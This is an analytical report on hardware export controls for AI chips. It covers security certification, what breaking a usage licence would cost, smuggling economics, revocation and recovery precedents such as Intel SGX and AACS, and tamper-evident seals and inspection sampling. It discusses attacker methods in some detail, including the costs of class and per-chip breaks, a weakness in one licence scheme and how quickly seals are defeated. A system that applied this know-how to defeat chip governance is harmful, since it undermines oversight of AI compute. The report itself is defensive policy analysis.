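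The paper also tests whether more demanding evaluations went with fewer or milder flaws, using rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1. EAL had no detectable relationship with the number of flaws (−0.02), but products with higher EALs tended to have less severe flaws on average (−0.28). The vulnerability-analysis level showed a similar pattern (−0.08 for number and −0.34 for average severity). The paper calls the severity relationships strong, but a rank correlation of −0.28 accounts for only about 8 per cent of the variation in severity rankings (0.28² ≈ 0.08). Products with higher EALs may also be simpler or have more careful makers, which could explain some of the difference in severity.

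This evidence has little bearing on tamper resistance, because the analysis left out smartcards. The smartcard industry rarely reports flaws to the public database, and the matching found only two distinct flaws across 23 smartcard certificates: ROCA and the one in Google's Titan security key. The remaining data mostly cover other products, whose common flaws resembled those in open-source software.

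A product can also keep its certificate despite an unfixed flaw. Janovsky and colleagues examined 25 updates to certified products with known vulnerabilities. One, issued three years after certification, fixed three flaws that had been public before the product was certified. Several others described the flaws as outside the evaluated boundary. *Chain of trust* (2024), a follow-up study, found that some manufacturers had narrowed the boundary after a flaw emerged instead of fixing it and seeking recertification. Patel's 2026 study lists ways evaluations fail but does not estimate how often they do.

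### Evidence in favour of certification

Certified smartcards are much harder to attack than most electronics of similar price. Masaryk University's *Cryptographic smartcards* (2021) calls them "cheap yet relatively hard to attack despite physical access". The researchers who broke the Titan key needed about ten hours with the device and wrote that attacking a commercial secure chip without inside knowledge is usually very hard. Like Roche, they first had to find a similar product they could control. By comparison, the main equipment for the voltage attack on AMD's server processors cost about $42.

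This protection declines with age. Poll warns in *Attacking smartcards* that ten-year-old cards may be easy to break today. Certified payment equipment has also been vulnerable to simple attacks. Patel cites a PIN-entry terminal that an attacker could defeat by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto an internal wire.

Level 4 modules have a better public record. Few physical breaks are known, and nobody appears to have published a break of the IBM 4758's enclosure. Their sensors probably make attacks considerably harder. But the modules are expensive, and few researchers can afford to destroy several, so the shortage of published breaks may partly reflect a lack of testing.

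Published breaks can therefore make certification look either less or more effective than it is. Laboratories' detailed reports are confidential, so the public record omits flaws that evaluators find and manufacturers fix before a certificate is issued, and certification may prevent many breaks that nobody hears about. The record also omits successful attacks by intelligence agencies and favours attacks that a small team can afford, such as ROCA, TPM-FAIL and EUCLEAK, none of which required a focused ion beam. A better test, which nobody appears to have run, would give the same well-funded team a random sample of certified and uncertified chips and record how long each one resisted attack.

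### What an AI chip's certificate would need to cover

A certificate for an AI chip's security module would be useful only if its boundary included everything that a usage licence depends on: the boot ROM, the licence check, the meter, rollback protection, the glitch detectors and the circuit that stops the processor. Certifying a security core bought from a supplier would not be enough, as the Athena card shows. The laboratory would have to test how the GPU uses the core, and whether the owner could misuse the core by sending it commands from software, as Bond and Clayton did with IBM's module.

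FIPS 140 tests how well a module protects its keys, but an AI chip that has erased its keys could still do arithmetic. An evaluation of AI chips would have to check that the chip also stops working or becomes too slow to be useful. It would also have to cover the factory. ENISA's method treats a subcontracted mask maker as part of the developer's organisation, so evaluators examine the mask maker's security too. They could examine the equipment that loads Nvidia's identity keys in the same way.

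The evaluation should assume that the attacker owns the chips and has thousands of them, a failure-analysis laboratory and several years. Regulators could express this as a minimum attack score, but "high" would be too low a requirement if the attacker is a state. The evaluating laboratory should also report the estimated cost of developing the best attack it found and of repeating it on each further chip. For designs like flexHEG, evaluators would need a method for enclosures as well as for chips. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) provides a separate method for enclosures.

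The government should choose the laboratory, because a manufacturer that chooses and pays for its own evaluation has a reason to prefer a lenient one. The government would also need to plan for repeat testing, because a Common Criteria certificate applies to one version of a product in one configuration. A firmware update that fixes a flaw can therefore leave a chip uncertified. Its operator would then have to choose between certified firmware with a known flaw and repaired firmware that no laboratory has tested.

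## What one successful break costs and how many chips it unlocks

A government needs to know how much any attack on a governed chip costs to find and how much it costs to repeat on another chip. An attacker with 10,000 chips would much rather have a break that costs $50 million to find and nothing to repeat than one that costs $1 million to find and $100,000 a chip to repeat. The cost of repeating a break depends on what it gives the attacker.

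### Class breaks, leaked keys and work on each chip

A software class break, such as the boot ROM error in Nvidia's Tegra X1, costs the least to repeat. Once someone has written a program to exploit the flaw, unlocking another chip takes minutes.

A leaked key that all devices share, such as HDCP's master key, has much the same effect, because an attacker only has to obtain it once. Stealing a licence issuer's signing key would also have this effect, although no chip contains that key.

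An attacker with a single device key can impersonate many machines, as in TEE.fail, if the verifier checks what a machine is running but not which machine it is. The attacker can use the stolen key to make any number of false statements until somebody revokes it, but not to unlock a chip.

Other attacks, such as Tarnovsky's on the Infineon security chip, require physical work on every chip. The attacker pays for this work each time and ruins some of the chips.

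### The added cost per working chip

Suppose an attacker wants N working chips. Let F be the cost of finding the break, including any chips ruined during the research. Let m be the cost of the work on each chip, y the share of chips that survive it, and V the price of a chip. To end up with one working chip, the attacker has to start with 1/y chips, pay for work on all of them and replace the 1/y − 1 that fail. The added cost per working chip is therefore

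F/N + m/y + V(1/y − 1)

This comes on top of the price of the working chip itself. It leaves out delay and the risk of getting caught.

Nobody has published a break of a usage licence on an AI chip, so all the inputs in the two cases below are assumptions. Both cases use F = $50 million, N = 10,000 and V = $30,000. The $50 million is a generous research budget for one chip, since the classified US project against commercial security products had $35 million in 2012 to cover 50 products.

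In the easy case, a technician attaches a small device to each board at a cost of $500, and 95 per cent of the chips survive:

5,000 + 500/0.95 + 30,000 × (1/0.95 − 1) ≈ $7,100

In the laborious case, a laboratory has to edit every chip at a cost of $50,000, and 70 per cent survive:

5,000 + 50,000/0.7 + 30,000 × (1/0.7 − 1) ≈ $89,300

Research makes up 70 per cent of the added cost in the easy case and less than 6 per cent in the laborious one. A state could spend far more on research and also spread it over more chips. If F is $1 billion, the whole budget that Petrie gives his secret project, the results are:

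| Assumed research cost and number of chips | Easy case | Laborious case |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million, 10,000 chips | $7,100 | $89,300 |
| $1 billion, 10,000 chips | $102,100 | $184,300 |
| $1 billion, 100,000 chips | $12,100 | $94,300 |

The state's research alone adds $100,000 per chip if the state has 10,000 chips, and $10,000 per chip if it has 100,000. However many chips it has, the laborious break also requires about $84,300 per chip for the editing and the ruined chips.

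Physical work also takes time. To get 100,000 working chips in the laborious case, the state would have to start with about 143,000. If each machine could edit one chip a day (another invented figure), 100 machines would need almost four years, and the chips would lose much of their value in the meantime.

For an attacker in a hurry, the four-year estimate supports Ansari's view that attacks on individual chips do not scale, even for a state. Cost may be less of an obstacle than time, depending on what other computing power the attacker could get.

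### Permitted chips, rented chips and domestic chips

For commercial attackers and well-resourced private groups, Ansari asks whether tampering costs more than complying. But a Chinese company that cannot get a US licence cannot lawfully buy the restricted chip at any price. For that company, it is more useful to compare the cost of tampering with the cost of its next-best source of computing power.

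It might buy a less restricted Nvidia chip. According to *Huawei-Aktie* (2026), a German market report, the US Commerce Department has judged applications to export Nvidia's H200 to China case by case since January. The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* (2026) reported in April that the US and Chinese governments had both approved exports, but that no H200s had shipped because the two disagreed over the conditions. A licensed H200 appears to have no public price in China.

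Renting abroad is often cheaper than breaking a chip. In mid-October, an index of actual transactions put the rental price of an H100 at $2.74 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), while the median advertised price was $3.53. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand price to $4.50 on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026).

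Renting an H100 continuously for a year at $2.74 an hour costs about $24,000. Buying one for the assumed $30,000 and unlocking it would cost $37,100 in the easy case, or about 19 months' rent, and $119,300 in the laborious case, or almost five years' rent. The rent also covers the building, the electricity and the rest of the server, which the owner of a smuggled chip has to pay for separately.

However, the United States is making large rentals much harder for Chinese companies. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a Commerce Department rule due to take effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for covered chips destined for a data centre that gives a company based in China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule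 Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Existing operators have 90 days to get a licence, according to the same article.

A training run on 10,000 H100s would exceed that limit about 13 times over. Splitting the run among small data centres would not avoid the rule, because the rule adds together linked centres that share a workload. A company with many small, unrelated jobs could still rent below the limit. But Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that Nvidia's partners also face a 51 per cent non-Chinese quota, and that rentals and permitted cards were running short.

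Chinese chips are the remaining lawful option, but a shortage of high-bandwidth memory has raised their prices. Mint's *Chinas AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* put Huawei's most advanced AI card, the Ascend 950DT, at more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,300) in September. That is almost the same as the cost of an H100 unlocked in the easy case. In the laborious case, one unlocked H100 costs as much as three 950DTs.

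Sources disagree on how good a substitute the 950DT is. *Huawei-Aktie* cites the German technology site ComputerBase's view that even Nvidia's older Hopper chips, which include the H100, outperform China's newest models. It also reports that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs. An attacker who could get enough 950DTs would have little reason to edit chips one by one.

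### What smugglers could afford

Black-market prices give some idea of how much buyers would pay for Nvidia chips if they had to break them first. A server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips sells for about $550,000 in the United States, but in April it cost about $1 million in China. *倒卖B300* (2026), an article in the Chinese magazine Caijing (财经杂志), reports quotes in Shenzhen of more than 17 million yuan, or about $2.5 million, in October. By late November, traders were quoting about $3 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China*.

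These are asking prices, and many of the people quoting them have nothing to sell. Caijing describes a broker who searched for two months without making a sale. One evening he joined 40 or 50 people outside a hotel where a seller was said to be staying, and everyone he asked was another middleman. But a Washington Post reporter who visited a Shenzhen market was also quoted about $3 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*.

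At $3 million per server, the markup over the US price is about $306,000 per chip. If V is one eighth of the US server price, or $68,750, and the other inputs stay the same, the laborious break costs about $105,900 per chip. A smuggler could break all eight chips in a server and still have about $1.6 million of the markup left for transport, bribes and profit. The work on each chip would have to cost about $190,000, instead of $50,000, to use up the whole markup.

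At April's price, the markup was only about $56,000 per chip, so the laborious break would have lost money, while the easy one would have cost about $9,100 and still made a profit. Whether a lock is strong enough to stop smuggling therefore depends on the price. A lock that cuts off supply also raises that price, which can make the lock worth breaking.

### What limits the spread of a break

Giving each chip its own key raises m, because the attacker has to repeat the extraction for each chip. But unique keys don't protect against a flaw in the licence check itself.

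Design variety, such as the mix of security blocks that Petrie proposes, makes class breaks more expensive to find. How much it helps depends on what differs between the blocks. Changing the physical layout forces an attacker to work out new ion-beam edits, but a logic error would remain in every layout. A different signature algorithm protects against a breakthrough in code-breaking but might rely on the same faulty random number generator.

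Suppose each chip had four independently designed kinds of block, and an attacker had to spend $50 million to break each kind. Research would then cost an attacker with 10,000 chips $20,000 per chip, up from $5,000 with one kind of block, but an attacker with 100,000 chips would spend only $2,000 per chip. Variety therefore deters small attackers more than it deters a state. If each kind of block instead protected a different quarter of the chips, one $50 million break would still unlock a quarter of them.

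Variety also helps only if each kind of block is strong. One of Petrie's alternatives uses no cryptography. Each block holds 10,000 secret bits that the issuer also knows, and a valid licence must supply 50 of them, which the block picks at random. The owner passes each licence to the block and can read the bits in it, so after five years the owner could know half of the 10,000. About 25 of the 50 bits requested would then be unknown, and Petrie estimates that guessing them would take about a year at one guess a second (2²⁵ ≈ 34 million).

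That estimate assumes the owner keeps guessing at the same typical set of bits. If he could make the block pick a new set after each wrong guess, each bit in his answer would have a 3/4 chance of being right, because he knows half the bits and guesses the rest correctly half the time. He would then need about (4/3)⁵⁰, or 1.8 million, attempts, which would take six weeks at two seconds each.

Different kinds of block would still share a power supply, design software and a factory. A manufacturer also has to test every extra design, because a faulty block could lock out a lawful owner.

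Using a different signing key for each batch of chips limits the damage from a stolen key. If an issuer divided a million chips into 100 batches, someone who stole one key could license 10,000 of them. But if the issuer kept all 100 keys in one vault, a thief might steal them all. Batch keys also don't protect against a flaw in the chips' circuits.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes moving verification from the AI chip to separate hardware, which would be easier to specialise and replace. It argues that checks built into the chip will probably have flaws that take a major effort to repair, which might mean replacing millions of chips. Separate hardware could work for a country that has agreed to inspections, but a smuggler would run the chips without it.

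The paper also cites an unnamed expert who said researchers had broken every hardware security module (a sealed device like the IBM 4758) that they got hold of. This is one person's recollection, and it goes further than the published record.

### When the attacker keeps the method secret

If a state keeps its method private, the manufacturer won't know what to patch, and the flaw may carry over into later chips that reuse the same code or circuits. If a $1 billion break worked on three generations of chips, and the state obtained 100,000 of each, the research would cost about $3,300 per chip.

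The state also has good reason to keep a successful break secret. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* points out that covertly evading the controls could bring significant economic or military advantages. The licence issuer would see very little evidence of the break, because an unlocked chip has no need to contact the issuer, and a chip that stops renewing its licence could instead be faulty, in storage or scrapped.

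The method becomes harder to keep secret as the number of chips grows, because more technicians, drivers and data-centre staff have to know about it. Black-market prices might also reveal it. If locked chips sold in Shenzhen for nearly as much as unlocked ones, US officials could reasonably suspect that somebody was unlocking them.

A state could hide a break more easily if it unlocked 10,000 chips for one government laboratory instead of 100,000 for its whole industry. If the break took $1 billion of research, the research cost per chip would then be $100,000 instead of $10,000. At that price, a company would probably rent chips or buy Huawei's instead, but a government that wanted the chips for a weapons programme might pay.

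## Patching, revoking and recovering after a root of trust is broken

A manufacturer that learns of a break can try to make its chips trustworthy again. A full recovery has six steps:

1. Someone detects the break and tells the manufacturer.
2. The manufacturer writes a fix, and owners install it.
3. Each repaired chip permanently refuses the old firmware.
4. Each repaired chip gets a new attestation key.
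5. The manufacturer revokes the old keys.
6. Verifiers stop accepting reports signed with the old keys.

Intel's SGX is the best-measured example of recovery. The company's *Platform Security Guidance* lists five rounds of recovery for Intel enclaves between February 2024 and February 2026.

Academic researchers found and published the SGX flaws described earlier, so Intel knew what to fix. Someone who steals a key and keeps the theft secret is harder to catch. Intel's first attestation scheme could make such a theft even harder to detect, because it had a mode that hid which processor had signed a report. In that mode, a service that received a thousand reports signed with one stolen key might not have noticed that they shared a key. Under the newer scheme, each machine has its own certification key, so if Intel knows which machine was compromised, it can revoke that one without affecting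 the others.

### Blocking a return to old firmware

Many chips implement rollback protection with fuses, tiny switches that the chip can change only once. Suppose a chip has blown four of its 32 rollback fuses. Its start-up code then accepts only firmware version 4 or higher. Once version 5 has run, the chip blows a fifth fuse, and version 4 will no longer start.

The chip can blow fuses to block older firmware only 32 times, so the manufacturer has to save them for important fixes. The owner also can't go back to the old version if the new one causes trouble. The protection also depends on the code that counts the fuses. Nintendo used fuses in the Switch, but a flaw in the boot ROM of its Tegra chip let owners run their own code before the count was checked.

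Intel also ties its keys to the firmware version. According to *TEE*, a presentation by an Intel engineer (Anati, 2016), each updatable component has a security version number. The processor combines these numbers with its root key in a one-way calculation, so a security fix produces new keys. As with AMD's hash chain, newer firmware can calculate the older keys, which it needs to read data saved earlier, but older firmware cannot calculate the newer ones.

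Both designs fail if someone reads the root key. According to heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX*, Mark Ermolov, a researcher at the Russian company Positive Technologies, says he has read one from an Intel processor, though the article's headline describes an attack as unlikely. In principle, anyone with that key could calculate the machine's keys for every version, so updating the machine would not help.

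### Intel's recovery process

After a flaw becomes public, Intel releases new microcode or other components with higher version numbers. On older SGX machines, the update must come through the BIOS, the firmware that starts the computer. The processor calculates its attestation keys before the operating system loads, so an update from the operating system arrives too late to change them. Motherboard and computer makers must therefore test and release a BIOS for each product, and owners must install it. Intel has since added ways to apply some updates while a server is running.

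The updated machine gets a new certificate, and Intel updates the reference data that verifiers use. A verifier with the new data sees an unpatched machine as "OutOfDate", but by default the verifier doesn't get that data for a year:

| Round of recovery | Flaws made public | New data becomes the default |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 13 May 2025 | 13 May 2026 |
| 20 | 12 August 2025 | 12 August 2026 |
| 21 (TDX only) | 10 February 2026 | 10 February 2027 |

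Between 10 February and 13 May 2026, all three rounds were public, but a verifier on the default setting enforced none of them. A verifier can get the new data on the day of disclosure by adding a parameter to its request. In 2023 Intel said the usual delay was six to eight weeks, so the default has become much more lenient.

Intel delays marking machines out of date because doing so immediately could deny service to a large percentage of a customer's users. Under the old scheme, Intel's server evaluated every report and applied the same grace period to everyone, although some companies wanted a longer one and others wanted none. Verifiers can now set their own grace period and can even accept expired reference data.

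Recovery can also go wrong for ordinary reasons. In 2025 Intel found that its early data for round 19 required a BIOS update on some machines that should have needed only an update through the operating system. Intel's support page *Encountered Error* covers machines that are still rejected as out of date after their owners have followed the recovery procedure. The remedy is to install the latest BIOS and reset SGX to its factory state.

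### How long vulnerable machines stayed trusted

In *SoK: SGX.Fail*, van Schaik, Seto and colleagues (2024) measured how quickly fixes reached owners. They downloaded every BIOS update they could find from six manufacturers and searched them for microcode that fixed any of six SGX flaws. They identified 173,000 microcode updates, of which about 5,300 were the first to fix one of those flaws on a particular product.

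A typical manufacturer had fixes for half of its products within 52 days of disclosure. HP was the fastest, with a median of 25 days, and Lenovo the slowest, with 125. These figures understate the delay because they leave out products that never got a fix and the time owners took to install one. By comparison, the paper cites a study of software flaws in which 78.8 per cent had a fix by the day they became public.

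Intel was slow to withdraw trust after ÆPIC Leak became public on 9 August 2022. Two months later, its attestation service still rated affected machines as trusted, and Intel planned to change this by 7 March 2023, 210 days after disclosure. After the researchers reported what they had done since August, Intel brought the date forward to 29 November for some machines, but only to January for popular servers and desktops.

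The researchers joined Secret Network, a blockchain service that keeps the same master key in every node's enclave, by registering an affected server. Registration cost less than a dollar, according to Genkin and Garman's talk on the research, *SGX.Fail*. The network accepted the server's attestation and sent it the master key, which the researchers extracted. The key had not changed since private contracts launched in September 2020, so it could decrypt every private transaction since then, though the researchers decrypted only their own.

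Secret Network blocked all new registrations, then worked with Intel to keep out the affected types of processor, and finally moved to a new master secret. This protected only later transactions. Earlier transactions remained on a public blockchain, where anyone who had copied the first secret could still read them.

Van Schaik and colleagues also broke PowerDVD, the only program licensed to play ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs on a PC. Its maker, CyberLink, accepted machines that Intel had already marked out of date. The researchers extracted attestation keys from an unpatched computer using Foreshadow, an attack public since 2018, and used them to forge an attestation report. CyberLink's server then sent them disc keys, which they used to play a film on a Linux computer that had no SGX.

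Intel's delay left Secret Network exposed. CyberLink already had a warning but chose not to enforce it, which made commercial sense because many of its customers would have struggled to update a BIOS. A government that required attestation from thousands of foreign data centres would face similar pressure to keep accepting old firmware.

### Flaws that no update can fix

Firmware can work around many hardware faults, as Anati points out, but not boot ROM flaws or the weakness in server memory encryption behind TEE.fail.

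A verifier can fall back on a list of approved machines in known places and accept a report only if it comes from a listed processor. A key stolen from any other machine is then useless. The blog post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, describes how operators of enclave networks responded to the memory-bus attacks. Every network that published a response either already controlled who could join or added such controls afterwards.

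One scheme, Proof of Cloud, sends people to confirm that a particular provider has a particular processor. According to the post, these checks do not scale, and the public register had no lookup interface. Intel has proposed that building operators sign a statement for each machine instead. Resetting a machine would give it a new identity, so old statements, and reports forged under the old identity, would stop working. But an owner who still had the machine and the interposer could extract the new key as well.

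An approved list could work for AI chips in a cooperative cloud company's data centre, but not for chips in a rival state's laboratory, where nobody trustworthy could vouch for them.

### Blu-ray players and Estonian identity cards

AACS, the copy protection on Blu-ray discs, can shut out a compromised player without contacting it. Each player holds many keys, most of them shared with different groups of other players. If there were eight players, a disc could normally carry its media key encrypted once, under a key that all eight share. To exclude player 3, the manufacturer encrypts the media key three times, under a key shared by players 1 and 2, a key that only player 4 holds, and a key shared by players 5 to 8. Player 3 has none of these keys and cannot play the disc.

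AACS uses a more compact version in which one key can cover every player in a group except those in a smaller group within it. Each copy of PowerDVD received 253 keys from a section of the system with room for about 4.2 million players. By comparing published discs, van Schaik and colleagues found that one series of updates had excluded 45 players and a later one a block of 1,000.

The exclusion applies only to discs made afterwards, so a pirate with a leaked key can still open old discs but not new releases. The paper recommends giving small groups of PowerDVD users different keys and using a tracing feature in the latest version of AACS. If a pirated film appeared, the feature would help identify the leaked key, and revoking that key would affect few honest customers.

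ROCA, the flaw in Infineon's key-generating library, affected about 760,000 Estonian identity cards. Estonia suspended the cards' digital certificates in November 2017 and let cardholders load new keys online or at a government office. Few people needed a new card, because the chip also supported a signing method that did not depend on the flawed code. Certificates that had not been updated by the end of March 2018 became permanently invalid.

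The state knew who held every card, and many people needed theirs for banking, prescriptions and official business. Suspension was tolerable because the card remained valid as a physical identity document and a repair was available.

### The diverted chip

Unlike an Estonian cardholder, the owner of a diverted AI chip doesn't want to return it to good standing. If new firmware fixes a vulnerability the owner is exploiting, the owner won't install it, so the fuses that would block the old version never blow.

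Revocation does not help much either. It adds the chip's certificate to a list that verifiers consult, but a chip with no internet connection cannot check that list, and it does not need a certificate to do arithmetic. Revocation can stop the owner from passing location checks or selling confidential computing to customers who check attestations, but a laboratory training its own models offline does not need to do either.

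AACS can revoke a player that is offline because each new film comes on a new disc, and the disc carries the revocation. The nearest equivalent for an AI chip is an expiring licence, which the issuer can stop renewing without contacting the chip.

Licences could also force updates, as CNAS's security module would. If licences lasted 30 days, data centres would have at most 30 days to install a fix. This would work even after a partial break, such as a firmware flaw that let an owner fake location replies but not skip the licence check or forge a firmware report. The issuer could demand the fixed version, and the owner would have to install it or lose the use of the chip.

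All of this depends on the chip's expiry logic still working. An owner who has disabled the check does not need to renew the licence, so the issuer could impose its demands only on owners who had not disabled it. An owner could also store a chip whose licence has lapsed and revive it if somebody published a break a year later.

### Revoking a whole model

When a flaw affects every chip of a model, officials could revoke the whole model. Suppose, using invented figures, that a million chips were in use and 20,000 had been diverted. Refusing all new licences would stop the 980,000 honestly owned chips, worth $29.4 billion at $30,000 each, but diverted chips whose owners had already disabled the licence check would keep running.

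An attacker could reasonably doubt that any government would do this. By default, Intel waits a year before marking unpatched machines as out of date in its data, even though honest owners only need to install a BIOS update. Estonia suspended hundreds of thousands of certificates, but it could offer cardholders a repair. To remedy a boot ROM flaw, the manufacturer would have to offer new chips.

Smaller groups would make the threat more believable. If the million chips were in 100 batches with separate licence keys, and the 20,000 diverted chips came from five of them, revoking those five keys would stop 30,000 honestly owned chips instead of 980,000. Replacing those 30,000 chips would cost $900 million. Revoking by batch would be a sensible response to a stolen batch key, but not to a flaw in circuits that every batch shares.

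A law could settle in advance who pays for replacements and how long owners have to make them. It would also have to cover old chips. Intel stops providing updates to the broad market when a processor reaches a set age, and may then offer them for a fee. If Nvidia did the same, a licence that required current firmware could shut down an honest owner's older chips unless the issuer exempted them, which would leave their known flaws in place.

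## Tamper evidence and inspection as an alternative to tamper-proof chips

Updates and revocation work only on chips whose owners need to stay in good standing. Inspectors could also catch owners who cheat but want to appear honest. It may be impossible to build a chip that no laboratory can open, but one that shows signs of having been opened might be enough, provided someone inspects it and cheating has consequences.

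### The case for sufficient security

Ansari argues that the right standard for governed chips is tamper-evident assurance instead of absolute tamper-proofing, and sets a different requirement for each type of attacker:

| Attacker | Likely methods | What the hardware has to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Companies avoiding licence costs or reporting rules | Altered firmware, disguised workloads, flaws in the licence check | Cheating costs more than complying |
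| Well-funded private groups in permissive countries | Voltage faults and side-channel attacks on selected chips | Cheating costs more than complying |
| States with failure-analysis laboratories | Opening, probing and editing chips; back doors planted during manufacture | Inspections, cross-sections of chips or registry records can reveal the cheating |

The last row is modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. CNAS also accepts tamper-evident chips for places that inspectors can visit, but adds that someone would have to track who owns the chips.

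The argument depends on the odds of detection and the size of the penalty. Suppose a cheat gains G if nobody notices and loses L if caught, and the chance of being caught is p. Cheating then pays on average only if

(1 − p) × G > p × L

If the probability of detecting tampering, p, is 95 per cent, a penalty larger than one-nineteenth of the gain is enough to deter it. If p is 10 per cent, the penalty has to exceed nine times the gain. Without inspections, no penalty is large enough.

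Lennart Heim, a researcher on the governance of computing power, has cautioned that on-chip mechanisms add little over software unless they resist tampering. A cloud company willing to follow a rule can already report its usage from billing records, so special hardware is worth its cost mainly when the owner might cheat. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* calls robust anti-tamper techniques essential, potentially even against states.

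Tamper evidence answers only part of this objection. The hardware no longer has to keep the owner out, but the owner must not be able to erase or forge the evidence, and preventing that also requires secure hardware.

### Enclosures, keys and unique marks

The best-known way to protect a whole circuit is an active mesh, like the one in flexHEG's enclosure, which makes the device erase its keys if someone cuts the mesh. An inspector can then check for tampering by having the device sign a random number, which it cannot do without its key. The weakness of this approach is that the mesh needs a battery.

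Another kind of enclosure lets the device calculate its key each time it starts instead of storing one. Manufacturing leaves small random differences in the electrical properties of a foil wrapped around the circuit, and the device measures these to produce the key. Drilling through the foil changes the measurements, so the device can no longer produce the same key. The enclosure needs no battery because there is no stored key to steal while the power is off.

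Engineers call a component like this foil a physical unclonable function, and *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) considers using such components as a root of trust. Heat and age also change the measurements, so the device has to tolerate some errors. If it took 1,000 bits from the foil and could correct 100 wrong ones (invented figures), it would not detect a hole that changed only 40. The key is also in memory while the device runs, so the device must still detect drilling during that time.

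Unique marks let inspectors check that a part is the original. Some seals use a bundle of optical fibres looped through a container's lock. An inspector photographs the end of the bundle and compares the picture with an earlier one, because a cut or replaced bundle produces a different pattern. The random texture of a chip's package, or glitter set in resin over a server's screws, could work the same way.

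A matching mark does not show that the circuits inside are genuine. *Name that Ware, January 2023* (2023) notes that someone looking only at the outside of a package can hardly tell a chip from an inferior clone. Imaging the silicon through the back reveals much more, including added input and output circuits and probably any redesigned blocks of logic. Power wiring on the back of future chips would obstruct this imaging.

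Marks on the package also don't reveal attacks that leave it closed. The researchers who broke AMD's security processors with voltage faults worked through the motherboard, so a seal would have to cover the whole board to reveal such an attack. Technicians would then have to break the seal for every repair.

### How quickly seals fail

A seal records whether someone has opened a container but is not designed to keep them out. A vulnerability assessment team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, spent years testing seals. In *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, Johnston and Garcia reported that they had learned to defeat all 94 seals they studied. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) described 289 attacks on a larger set of seals, including at least one successful attack on each.

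The team counted a seal as defeated only if someone could remove it and then put it back, or replace it with a counterfeit, without detection. Johnston (2006), in *Tamper-Indicating Seals*, gives the results for 244 designs, 46 of them in use somewhere in the world for nuclear safeguards:

| Measure | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to defeat a seal | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Time to devise a successful attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |
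| Tools and supplies for the first attack | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of each later attack on the same kind of seal | 62 cents | 5 cents |

One person working alone defeated every seal within about 30 minutes. Expensive seals did little better than cheap ones, with each extra dollar of price adding an average of 0.3 seconds to the time needed to defeat a seal. Electronic seals had more parts to attack, and inspectors tended to believe the electronic reader even when the seal showed obvious damage.

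These times are for practised attackers, and becoming proficient often took much longer than devising the attack. But an owner with a warehouse of sealed servers would have plenty of time to practise.

About 60 per cent of the attacks had simple, cheap countermeasures, such as giving inspectors a genuine seal to compare with the one in front of them, and another 30 per cent had more complicated ones, so Johnston did not conclude that seals are useless. According to the 2002 study, however, users almost never adopted these countermeasures.

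The team also proposed a better kind of seal. An ordinary seal has to preserve evidence of a break-in until an inspector arrives, which gives the intruder time to hide it. An "anti-evidence" seal stores a secret and erases it as soon as it detects an intrusion. To conceal the break-in, the intruder would have to guess the secret, and the odds of guessing a four-byte secret are 1 in 4.3 billion.

One prototype, the Time Trap, cost less than $8 in parts. It sits inside the container. When someone opens the container, the device displays the time and a two-letter code calculated from that time and a secret key, then erases the key. The owner can calculate the correct code for the time of an authorised opening, but someone who broke in earlier cannot predict it. Inspectors who must report the code have to look at the seal, so they cannot falsely claim to have checked it.

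A chip enclosure that erases its identity key when tampered with works on the same principle. It would fail if the attacker copied the key before triggering the erasure, because the attacker could then use the copy to impersonate the damaged device.

### How many chips to inspect

Examining every chip in a large data centre would be slow and disruptive, so inspectors would check a random sample. If an owner has altered 100 of its 10,000 chips, or 1 per cent, inspectors who check 300 have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered chip. A sample of 300 would give about the same chance if the owner had 100,000 chips and had altered 1 per cent of them.

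Sampling is less likely to catch tampering if the owner alters fewer chips. If only 10 of the 10,000 were altered, inspecting 300 would find at least one about 26 per cent of the time, and inspectors would have to examine about 2,600 for a 95 per cent chance. Inspectors may also fail to recognise an altered chip when they examine it. If they recognised one only half the time, a sample of 300 in the original example would succeed 78 per cent of the time, and they would need about 600 for a 95 per cent chance.

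Inspecting whole servers, which usually hold eight GPUs each, can miss altered chips if the owner groups them together. All 100 altered chips could fit in 13 of the 1,250 servers. Inspecting 38 randomly chosen servers would cover 304 chips but would have only about a 33 per cent chance of including any of those 13. Choosing 300 individual chips at random instead would interrupt work on about 270 servers, more than a fifth of the data centre.

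The calculation also assumes that inspectors have a complete list of the chips and choose which ones to inspect. An owner could hide altered chips by claiming they were away for repair, so inspectors would have to count a missing chip as a failure unless someone produced it soon afterwards.

### How nuclear inspectors use seals

Nuclear safeguards use seals as one part of a larger system. States declare their nuclear material, and inspectors measure it and keep accounts of where it is. They can then seal a container, and if the seal is intact on the next visit, they do not need to measure everything inside again. Ansari lists remote surveillance, environmental sampling and satellite imagery as the other parts of the system. Someone who defeated a seal and removed material would still have to explain the shortage at the next full measurement.

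The IAEA reports that its inspectors verified about 27,900 seals on nuclear material or critical equipment in 2021. With about 275 inspectors regularly in the field, that is roughly 100 seals each. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, an average of just over two per site.

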